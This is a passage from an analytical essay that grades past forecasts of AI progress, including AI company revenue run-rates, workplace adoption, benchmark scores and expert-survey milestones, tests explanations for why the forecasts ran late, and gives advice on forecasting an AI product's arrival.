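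For a fast-growing company, annualised revenue is much higher than actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's filing put its annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). But its actual revenue was only $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). If October's rate held through December, revenue for the whole year would be about $53 billion.

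The earned figures support the annualised ones. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $67 billion, close to the annualised figure of about $65 billion it reached by the end of July.

### Revenue forecasts for 2025

*When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B?* quotes an early forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly grown from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024, and wrote that if it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. That trend would have put revenue at about $8 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion in April. OpenAI reached $10 billion in June 2025, about two months later than the trend implied and later still than the dates he gave.

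Other forecasters expected slower growth. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, almost twice as much. The same respondents were nearly right about several benchmarks.

Epoch AI considered whether forecasters had misread the question and predicted the money earned during 2025 instead of annualised revenue. Such misreading probably accounts for little of the error. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year's, and 22 were vague. The organisers had also supplied an annualised starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have got an annualised answer.

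The organisers gave the starting figure as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part was out of date because it dated from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion, with $5.5 billion from OpenAI and $0.9 billion from Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and that even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

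The effect of the old figure depends on whether respondents noticed its date. Their median forecast was 3.4 times the figure they saw. If they expected that much growth during 2025, the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have raised their forecast to about $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap. But if they allowed for the 16 months since August 2024, they expected growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from $6.4 billion also gives $16 billion, so the old figure did not lower their forecast. In either case, most of the error came from underestimating growth.

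Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 111 gave a valid one. Only 57.7% of these ranges contained the actual figure, the lowest share for any numerical question in the survey. The shares for the five benchmarks were between 70% and 87%.

A separate group made almost the same forecast. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) shows a median of $15.7 billion from seven forecasters, with the middle half of the probability between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion. The result was just above that range. If forecasts are well calibrated, about a quarter of results should fall above such a range.

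At least one of the companies also underestimated its own revenue. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's "base case" projection for 2025 was about $2 billion. Its annualised revenue had passed $4 billion by the middle of that year and was about $9 billion at the end.

### Revenue forecasts for 2026

Todd writes that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. He adds that *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. His own median forecast for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which he admits may be too high.

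These forecasts correspond to different assumptions about growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and 4.7-fold in 2025, to $30 billion. In about the first seven months of 2026, it grew at a rate of 7.5-fold a year, to $105 billion. The total for the end of 2026 would depend on which of these rates continued.

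| Growth assumed for 2026 | Total at the end of 2026 | Nearest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1-fold, as in 2024 | $93 billion | LEAP superforecasters, $90 billion |
| 4.7-fold, as in 2025 | $141 billion | None |
| 7.5-fold, the pace of early 2026 | $225 billion | Todd, $225 billion |

The latest figures are about $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, or $131 billion together. So far, assuming that 2026 would be like 2025 has proved more accurate than either the superforecasters' forecast or Todd's. Todd's figure may cover more companies than these two, but the others are unlikely to make up a gap of over $90 billion.

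OpenAI appears to have predicted its own growth more accurately than Anthropic did. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of $21.4 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). Growth of 2.2-fold would take that to $47 billion, close to the current $50 billion. Fourfold growth would have taken Anthropic from $9 billion to $36 billion, less than half its October figure. This is only a rough test, because the companies may have been planning for total revenue over the year rather than annualised revenue.

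Simple extrapolation did better for Anthropic. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* calculated that straight-line trends on a logarithmic scale would put Anthropic at $100 billion and OpenAI at $60 billion by the end of 2026. The commenter doubted that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by so much with less computing power, but by late autumn Anthropic was ahead by about $30 billion.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

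OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), although news outlets reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because some investors wanted to compare the two companies directly.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they record sales made through partners such as cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model and the provider keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI would record only the $70 it receives. The profit is the same either way. Accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

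Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by about 6 to 10%. Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's figure by about 40%. The difference suggests that partners keep a much larger share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's. These adjustments give three ways to calculate the combined total.

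| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion |
| OpenAI's method for both | $73–76 billion | $50 billion | $123–126 billion |
| Anthropic's method for both | $81 billion | $70 billion | $151 billion |

All three totals are well above the superforecasters' $90 billion and well below Todd's $225 billion. The claim that the companies passed $90 billion by the summer is also still correct. At the end of July they had about $65 billion and $40 billion, a total of $105 billion, which OpenAI's method would reduce to between $98 billion and $101 billion. None of this depends on the mistaken figure, which appeared two months later.

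The comparison with *AI 2027* is even safer. Anthropic's revenue was already $47 billion in May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, so it passed the scenario's September figure at least four months early. OpenAI had also passed that figure by September, even by its own stricter method.

Annualised revenue can fall, so nobody can give a forecast for December a final score until then. But for the superforecasters to be right, the combined total would have to fall by almost a third within weeks.

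OpenAI is well behind its own revenue forecast. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company expected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast for December is easy to confuse with the adjusted figure for September. Forlini reports that revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's expectations. That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion by then, consistent with steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December. Revenue would have to grow by 40% in a month to reach the target.

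OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 50% between the second and third quarters, so its forecast of 40% growth in the fourth was below the recent trend. The company's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, released in November. Perhaps the earlier growth had depended on a few popular releases, in which case it was a mistake to expect the same growth from every new model.

Anthropic's growth has also slowed, though from a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third and calls this "not good growth". At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that in its filing the company reports a large jump in October but also warns that growth may slow sharply.

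### Use at work

Forecasts of use at work were also too low, but by less. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. He calls these shares of tasks, though the panel's question was about hours.

The forecast seems to have been out of date when the panel made it. Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys found that Americans used generative AI in 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. The panel's forecasters were therefore predicting no change from a figure already most of a year old. As with the AI Digest revenue question, the latest published number was out of date, and in a fast-growing market such publication delays make forecasts too low.

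The same two surveys can support very different forecasts for later years. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 11% at the end of 2027 and 17% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 16% in 2027 and almost 60% in 2030. Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027 and the LEAP median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 are both near the lower path. Two surveys nine months apart are too few to show which path is right.

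Time spent using AI is also different from time saved. In late 2024, respondents to the economists' survey said generative AI saved them time equal to about 1.4% of all work hours. That figure depends on workers' estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, which they may not know.

### Agents as products

Some adoption forecasts ran ahead of events. The best known is Altman's suggestion that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

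Altman was closest to right about programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to a comment on *Q1 2026 timelines update*. You and Bye suggest that such agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, and that this may explain why revenue grew so fast in 2026. If so, his forecast of the effect on programmers was perhaps a year too early.

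Agents have been slower to take over other office work. Franzen reports that in its October 2026 filing, Anthropic still described millions of autonomous collaborators working on weeks-long assignments as a goal.

*AI 2027* was more accurate about agents in 2025. It predicted that companies would widely advertise personal assistants that few people would use, while specialised programming agents would begin to change how programmers worked. This was easier to get right, however, because *AI 2027* came out only a few months before this part of its scenario was set.

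### Public concern

The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about AI. They forecast the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share was about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate.

Epoch AI found that some respondents expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would attract public attention. It suspects that many others just chose a round number. The results are also imprecise, since 0.6% of a typical 1,000-person poll is only six people.

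Respondents to such polls choose AI only if they rank it above the economy, immigration, health care and everything else, and someone can be very worried about AI without putting it first. Forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would become the public's top priority, but they may not have overestimated how many people were worried.

### Economic output and jobs

As Todd notes, most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. He wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

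These forecasts deserve only modest credit. Few technologies visibly affect a whole economy within three or four years, so predicting no large effect was the natural default. The forecasters also did not have to predict the year a large effect would appear, which would have been much harder.

Forecasters could predict economic output correctly and still greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue, because these companies are small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of world output, so even if it were twice what forecasters expected, the difference would not be visible in GDP.

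That would change if revenue kept growing at its recent pace. You and Bye calculate that if it tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. They argue that either growth slows a great deal within six years or AI transforms the economy, so people who expect rapid revenue growth and people who expect little economic change cannot both be right for much longer.

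### Impressive models and useful models

In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". If he is right, optimists should be more accurate at forecasting benchmark results, and sceptics at forecasting adoption.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on average about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue, even though most expected human-level AI fairly soon. Epoch AI thinks the survey as a whole largely supports Patel, but calls the revenue result a possible counterpoint because it suggests that AI was becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted.

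Revenue is good evidence of usefulness because customers have to give up something to pay, but it is imperfect. A company that is only experimenting with AI pays the same prices as one that depends on it, and may stop when the experiment ends. Free users contribute to revenue only through advertising.

Patel was also using a more demanding standard. He compared AI companies' revenue with the wages of the world's office workers, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, and argued that the companies earned so little by comparison because their models could not yet do most of that work. Even OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $131 billion is less than 1% of those wages.

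The data on work hours also support part of his claim. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about 2.4-fold between the end of 2024 and August 2025, from $5.5 billion to $13 billion. Over nearly the same period, the share of American work hours in which people used generative AI grew only 1.4-fold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the extra revenue came from other countries and from people using ChatGPT at home. But customers seem to have spent much more on AI for each hour they used it, while its spread through ordinary jobs was closer to what the cautious forecasters had expected.

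## Explanations for the late forecasts, tested

Most groups of forecasters underestimated what language models would be able to do and how much customers would pay for them. But the same groups sometimes overestimated change, for example in laundry-folding robots, public concern about AI and scores on SWE-Bench Verified. An explanation that would make every forecast late is therefore incomplete.

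### A constant distance

Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, is the observation that people put human-level AI about thirty years away, no matter when they make the forecast. Alexander suggests that thirty years is convenient because it is too far off for anyone to ask which current research will get there, but close enough to interest an audience. The forecaster will also probably have retired before anyone can check.

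In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested a similar belief, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, using 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert result weak evidence that experts favor that range, which seems right, since two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it. They also counted each survey as one prediction, so a poll of dozens of researchers had no more weight than one person's guess.

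The repeated surveys of AI researchers are a better test. If researchers always predicted that a milestone was the same number of years away, its date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, while if they had kept to their original dates, it would not have moved. Alexander found that the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. The mean shift was about one year later, because three difficult milestones moved 14 to 29 years earlier. Without those three, the mean was 3.3 years.

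Some of this movement was unavoidable. Seven of the 32 milestones had a 2016 median date of 2022 or earlier, but AI had not met them when the second survey closed. For example, respondents in 2022 could no longer predict that AI would master Angry Birds in 2020. By Alexander's figures, the median shift was 5.5 years for these seven milestones and one year for the other 25. The tendency to place milestones a constant number of years away was therefore much weaker than the overall median suggests.

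Researchers do seem to like round numbers. The median answer was exactly five or ten years for 18 of the 32 milestones in 2016 and for 22 in 2022. The most common answer fell from ten years to five, which moved the predicted date only from 2026 to 2027. But for five milestones the answer was the same number of years in both surveys, so the predicted date moved six years later.

For the five milestones that ChatGPT was the first to meet, the dates forecast in 2016 were too late by two years on average, and those forecast in 2022 were too late by almost seven.

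Platt's law fits the next survey badly. If researchers had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, their dates would have moved more than a year later between 2022 and 2023. Instead, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the 32 milestones moved one year earlier on average, and the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had evidently changed people's minds. The exception was famous unsolved problems in mathematics, where AI had not yet had a comparable success. In 2023, researchers thought AI was 27 years from solving one, and at the end of 2024 they thought it was about 30 years away. Perhaps people fall back on a familiar number of years when they have seen no recent progress.

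A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that technology executives also keep predicting breakthroughs the same number of years away. Checking this would require forecasts of the same event, made by the same executives over several years.

### Percentages and straight lines

Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect a score of 6% the next year, which is too low if the score doubles again to 8%.

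Scores cannot keep doubling either, because they cannot pass 100%. The log-odds scale accounts for the limits at both 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about −3.9 at 2%, zero at 50% and +3.9 at 98%. If a model starts with a low score and improves by the same amount on this scale each year, its score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

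On FrontierMath, extrapolating the log-odds of the score came closer to the later result than extrapolating the score in a straight line. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, which raised the log-odds by 3.51, from −3.89 to −0.38. Another rise of the same size would bring the log-odds to 3.13, or a score of about 96%, while adding another 38.7 percentage points would give only 79%. By September 2026, about nine months after the 40.7% score, the best score had reached 94%. At a steady pace, the log-odds method would have given 91% by then and the straight line 70%.

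But the log-odds forecast depends heavily on the starting score, which can matter more than the choice of curve. If the starting score is the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3, rather than 2%, the same method gives 60% for the end of 2026, barely above the straight line's 57%. If it is the 10% that Epoch AI measured for the released version of o3, the method gives 81%.

The method also fails when the first score is zero, since zero has no log-odds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's models went from 0% to only 5% between 2020 and 2024. Many people therefore expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, o3 scored above 75%.

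The log-odds scale can also show whether earlier forecasters misjudged the shape of the curve or the speed of progress. The table converts six forecasts and results into steps on this scale, using the o3 scores as the starting point where the organisers updated them.

| Benchmark and forecast date | Starting score | Result | Step forecast | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
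| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 67.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 24% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The 2021 contestants expected gains of about 6 percentage points on MATH and 13 on MMLU, but these gains are similar in log-odds, so the forecasts were consistent with the right kind of curve. The contestants mainly underestimated how fast models would improve, especially on MATH.

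SWE-Bench Verified is an exception in the other direction. o3 raised the best score from 55% to 71.7%, a gain of 0.7 in log-odds. Another gain of that size during 2025 would have brought the score to 84%, but it reached only 80.9%. Some respondents understood the curve and still forecast too high a score. Epoch AI reports that they expected about 90% because benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve.

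Faulty questions can lower the maximum score possible on a benchmark. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified are flawed, which would put the maximum at 90 to 95%. The actual score was well below that, so a forecaster could not have avoided the error just by assuming a lower maximum.

### Spending and computing power

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated future spending on training runs. A forecaster who thought this spending would level off had good reason to expect slower progress in AI. If this error was the main cause of the late forecasts, people who predicted spending correctly should have forecast AI progress much more accurately.

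Ajeya Cotra did predict them fairly well. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. The answer depended on how quickly companies would increase their spending, computing would become cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. According to Alexander, her median date for transformative AI was 2052.

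Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls the premises of Cotra's Bio Anchors report impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Nobody can confirm the twenty-year figure until the AI that the report forecast exists. According to a passage from the retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions*, Cotra's main error was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close.

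These rates lead to very different results within five years. An improvement of 30% a year multiplies what a given amount of computing can do by 3.7, while an improvement of 200% a year, which means tripling every year, multiplies it by 243. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper, which had measured progress on a single image-recognition task.

Better methods also contributed much to the record scores on MMLU and MATH in 2022, so a perfect forecast of spending would not have been enough to predict either score.

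Researchers may have underrated algorithms more generally. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the past decade. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have hurt it least. However, suspiciously many answered that an input had made no difference or all the difference, so some probably misunderstood the question.

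The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, even in hindsight. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon at 50% reliability. Of the 27 systems whose weights are not public, 19 had no compute estimate. An unexpectedly good score from one of those 19 could come from more compute, a better method or both.

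### Memories of hype

After decades of exaggerated promises, many people thought it wise to discount predictions about AI, as Bryan Caplan did when he bet that AI would not do well on his exams.

Past hype can explain only part of the error for some people. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as having felt it would be "hundreds of years" before AI produced anything remotely like a human mind. Someone correcting for exaggeration might turn a promised twenty years into forty or sixty, but probably not into several hundred.

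Participants in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon removal, despite those industries' histories of disappointment, so forecasters were not cautious about technology in general. The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that past disappointments made them cautious about AI. Researchers answered the 2016 survey just after Tay's failure and the launch of Facebook's bots, and their forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall. Researchers in 2022 had seen six more years of success, yet gave later dates for most of the tasks that AI soon mastered.

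The explanation works better for the low guesses that OpenAI's staff made about ChatGPT's popularity, since they had just seen BlenderBot and Galactica fail.

### Knowing the field but not the market

An AI researcher may know a lot about one kind of system and little about what companies will sell or people will want. Alexander points out that many survey respondents had built vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought carefully about the questions.

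Even specialists can be surprised by progress in their own field. Planned Obsolescence reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" to systems such as ChatGPT. A direct test would compare language researchers' forecasts with those of vision and robotics researchers on the same language tasks, but the published gradings of the surveys pool all respondents.

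The available evidence suggests that technical knowledge helps people forecast AI's abilities. Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark experiment.

Knowing a job well may also make it seem harder to automate. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name one of the last occupations AI would take over entirely. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics. The respondents may still be right, because solving problems is only part of such jobs.

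Technical knowledge was much less useful for forecasting adoption, as OpenAI's own staff showed by guessing too low. The AI Digest respondents also forecast benchmarks much better than revenue.

In the 2022 survey, experts forecast when laboratories could build AI that writes history essays or answers factual questions, not when they would sell it. Unfamiliarity with markets therefore cannot explain the errors in those forecasts.

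### Waiting for the slower trend

AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters had to decide whether the faster pace would last. Todd chose a forecast between the slower and faster trends, and it was too low. The LEAP experts forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, and the superforecasters forecast AI revenue for the same date. Both forecasts were close to what the slower trends implied.

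Expecting a slowdown was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to time horizons of 3.4 hours, if the old trend returns, and 6.4 hours, if the new one continues. The average, 4.9 hours, will be too high if the old trend returns and too low if the new one continues. One such miss doesn't show that the forecaster was biased. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias, but only if the forecasts don't all depend on the same trend.

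Pessimistic news had less effect on forecasts than one might expect. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall that when the AI Digest survey opened at the end of 2024, many people were debating whether AI scaling was "hitting a wall". Respondents still expected rapid progress on benchmarks, and overestimated it on SWE-Bench Verified. Their revenue forecasts were more cautious because many assumed growth would be no faster than in 2024.

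OpenAI's revenue did stop growing in the autumn of 2026, well short of its own forecast. People who expected a slowdown in 2025 expected it too early, but a forecaster who had ruled one out would eventually have predicted too much growth. This explanation also applies only to recent forecasts. The benchmark forecasters of 2021 could not have expected a return to the earlier pace after a speed-up that was still three years away.

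### Censoring

Many of the forecasts may look late only because people graded them too soon. People can count a milestone as early as soon as it arrives, but they can't call one late until its forecast date has passed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 milestones a median arrival time of five years, and each milestone that has not yet arrived has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in the next year. Half should remain after five years, so (1 − *h*)⁵ = ½, which makes *h* about 13%. On average, 2.6 milestones arrive in the first year and 6.8 within three years. No milestone can be late by then, so someone who graded the forecasts after three years would see only early arrivals and conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated progress. After five years, on average, ten milestones have arrived early and the other ten will be late, as expected with perfect calibration.

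The same method can be applied to the 2022 survey, in which the median wait was exactly five years for half of the 32 milestones. A milestone with a five-year median has a 3.4% chance of arriving within three months, so if all 32 had that median, about 1.1 would be expected in that time. Using each milestone's own median date gives almost the same total. ChatGPT came out between three and four months after the survey closed and met five of the milestones.

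If the milestones were independent, the chance of five or more arriving within three months would be about 1 in 200. But ChatGPT alone met all five. At the other extreme, if milestones always arrived in groups of five, an average of 1.1 milestones would mean an average of 0.22 groups, and the chance of at least one group would be about 1 in 5. The true chance is probably between the two. ChatGPT's success is therefore much weaker evidence against the researchers' forecasts than five separate surprises would have been.

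The result also looks less extreme over a longer period. By June 2023, when Alexander published his grading, AI had met six of the 29 milestones that were unmet when the survey began. The constant-chance calculation gives about three. Researchers still appear to have been too pessimistic, but by a factor of two instead of five.

Censoring cannot explain every error. Researchers also gave dates several years ahead for three tasks that AI had already done, though some may have thought the questions meant something harder. A forecast of a score or of revenue on a fixed date can prove too high or too low once that date arrives, so the large underestimates of MATH scores in 2022 and of AI revenue in 2025 were not caused by censoring.

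When Levermore graded the 2016 survey, he avoided much of the problem by comparing the number of milestones expected by early 2023 with the number AI had met. He found little sign of bias. Fifteen milestones in that survey had a median date of 2026. Now that those dates have arrived, a new grading could count the late milestones as well as the early ones.

### Question choice, grading and changing tests

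The choice of questions may also exaggerate the forecasters' errors. Benchmarks are a selective sample of AI's abilities, because developers concentrate on the tests that get attention. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-Bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on that test. AI may therefore improve faster on popular benchmarks than on most useful work.

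The researcher surveys are less vulnerable to this problem. AI Impacts chose the 32 milestones in 2016, before anyone knew which would arrive first, and the list includes robotics and games, where progress was slower than expected.

Alexander cites a broader analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of which were about AI. The crowd beat a simple formula that predicts an event from how often it has happened before, but the difference in scores was smaller on the AI questions (0.88) than overall (1.25). AI may be unusually hard to forecast, or Metaculus may have chosen harder questions about it.

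Forecasts could look too late if graders counted milestones that AI had not really met. Levermore (2023) acknowledges in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. The researchers would have been slightly too optimistic at the low end of his range for the number of milestones met, and much too pessimistic at the high end.

The verdicts on ChatGPT are also open to question. One of the five milestones it was judged to have met was answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but the first version often made up facts. Levermore changed his verdict on another, explaining an AI's moves in a computer game. If stricter judges had rejected both, ChatGPT would have met three milestones, which is still more than the 1.1 expected but much less remarkable for a single product.

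Changing a numerical test can change the rate of progress it measures. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on two versions of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the models were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version therefore corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes less than six for the same models. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and its 95% range runs from almost no difference between the versions to a factor of 1.4.

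Other researchers cannot easily check such results. Of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's sample, 52 came from METR's programme, so an error in METR's method could affect most of the evidence. But changes to METR's test do not affect the MATH scores, which came from a fixed set of problems, or the companies' revenue.

### Causes of the ability and adoption errors

The explanations fit the two kinds of forecast differently.

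| Explanation | Late forecasts of ability | Low forecasts of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant distance | Explains part of the 2022 survey, but not the changes in 2023 | Little evidence |
| Straight-line thinking | Explains some recent benchmark errors | Poor fit, because many forecasters multiplied revenue |
| Level spending | Explains low forecasts of training costs, but not the 2022 benchmark results | Little evidence |
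| Past hype | Weak | Good fit for ChatGPT's first users |
| Unfamiliar markets | Weak | Good fit |
| Return to the slower trend | Good fit for some forecasts since 2024 | Good fit for revenue until autumn 2026 |

For AI abilities, the best-supported explanation is that forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve, especially through better algorithms and training. This explains the errors on MATH and in Bio Anchors better than mistakes about the shape of a curve or the size of a budget. Extrapolating in a straight line and expecting a slowdown probably made some later forecasts worse. In the 2022 survey, a preference for familiar time spans contributed to the error, while early grading and one very capable product made it look larger.

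The people who guessed how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week had no comparable success to learn from, only failed products. Later forecasters of adoption had revenue figures, but only for a few years of unusually rapid growth. Epoch AI's respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world than on benchmarks, and Epoch thinks this was probably partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

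## How to forecast the arrival of an AI product

Forecasters should predict an AI product's abilities, release date and number of users separately, because some of these can be much more uncertain than others. In 2022 OpenAI's staff knew what their chatbot could do, could have been wrong about its release date by a few months, and underestimated its number of users by a factor of ten or more.

Each forecast also needs a deadline and a test that a stranger could apply, such as whether a model reaches a given score on a named benchmark, whether anyone in the United States can sign up for the product, or whether the company announces a given number of weekly users.

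### Combining the three forecasts

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates that by the end of 2028 there is an 80% chance that a chatbot will be able to prepare an ordinary household's tax return, a 70% chance that a company will release it if it exists, and a 30% chance that it will reach 100 million users if it is released. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168, or about 17%.

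Multiplying these probabilities is right only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 30% must be the chance of reaching 100 million users *given* that a company has released the product. If the forecaster meant 30% as the overall chance, it already allows for the possibility that nobody builds or releases the product, and the answer is 30%. Multiplying it by 0.8 and 0.7 would count that possibility twice.

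A less obvious version of the mistake is to judge how likely each step would be in an average future. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and fast progress makes all three steps easier.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability exists | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| A company would release it | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| It would attract 100 million users | 50% | 10% | 30% |
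| All three | 43% | 3% | 23% |

The averages match the forecaster's original numbers, but the true chance of all three events is 23%, not 17%. If the ability exists, progress has probably been fast, so the chance of release rises from 70% to 74%. If a company has also released the product, the chance of 100 million users rises from 30% to 39%.

Success at one step can also make a later step less likely. OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 and Anthropic held back the first Claude because of what the models could do. If companies are more reluctant to release more capable systems, treating capability and release as independent makes the estimated probability of a product too high.

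Another error is to add up the median time for each step, which tends to make forecasts too early. Suppose developers must achieve an ability, release a product that uses it, and then reach 100 million users, and that each step takes a median of one year after the previous one, with a constant chance of happening each month. The medians add up to three years, but the median for the whole sequence is about 3.9 years, because a long delay at any step can add far more time than a short one saves.

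### Finding the starting point

A forecaster can start by checking whether a laboratory already has a model with the ability the product needs. The forecasts behind Bryan Caplan's exam bet and Bill Gates's biology challenge failed so quickly because a much better model was already finished or nearly so. In the autumn of 2022, an outsider could have found Meena, LaMDA and InstructGPT but not GPT-4, so a search can confirm that an ability exists but can't rule it out. A forecaster who finds the ability still won't know when the product will be released.

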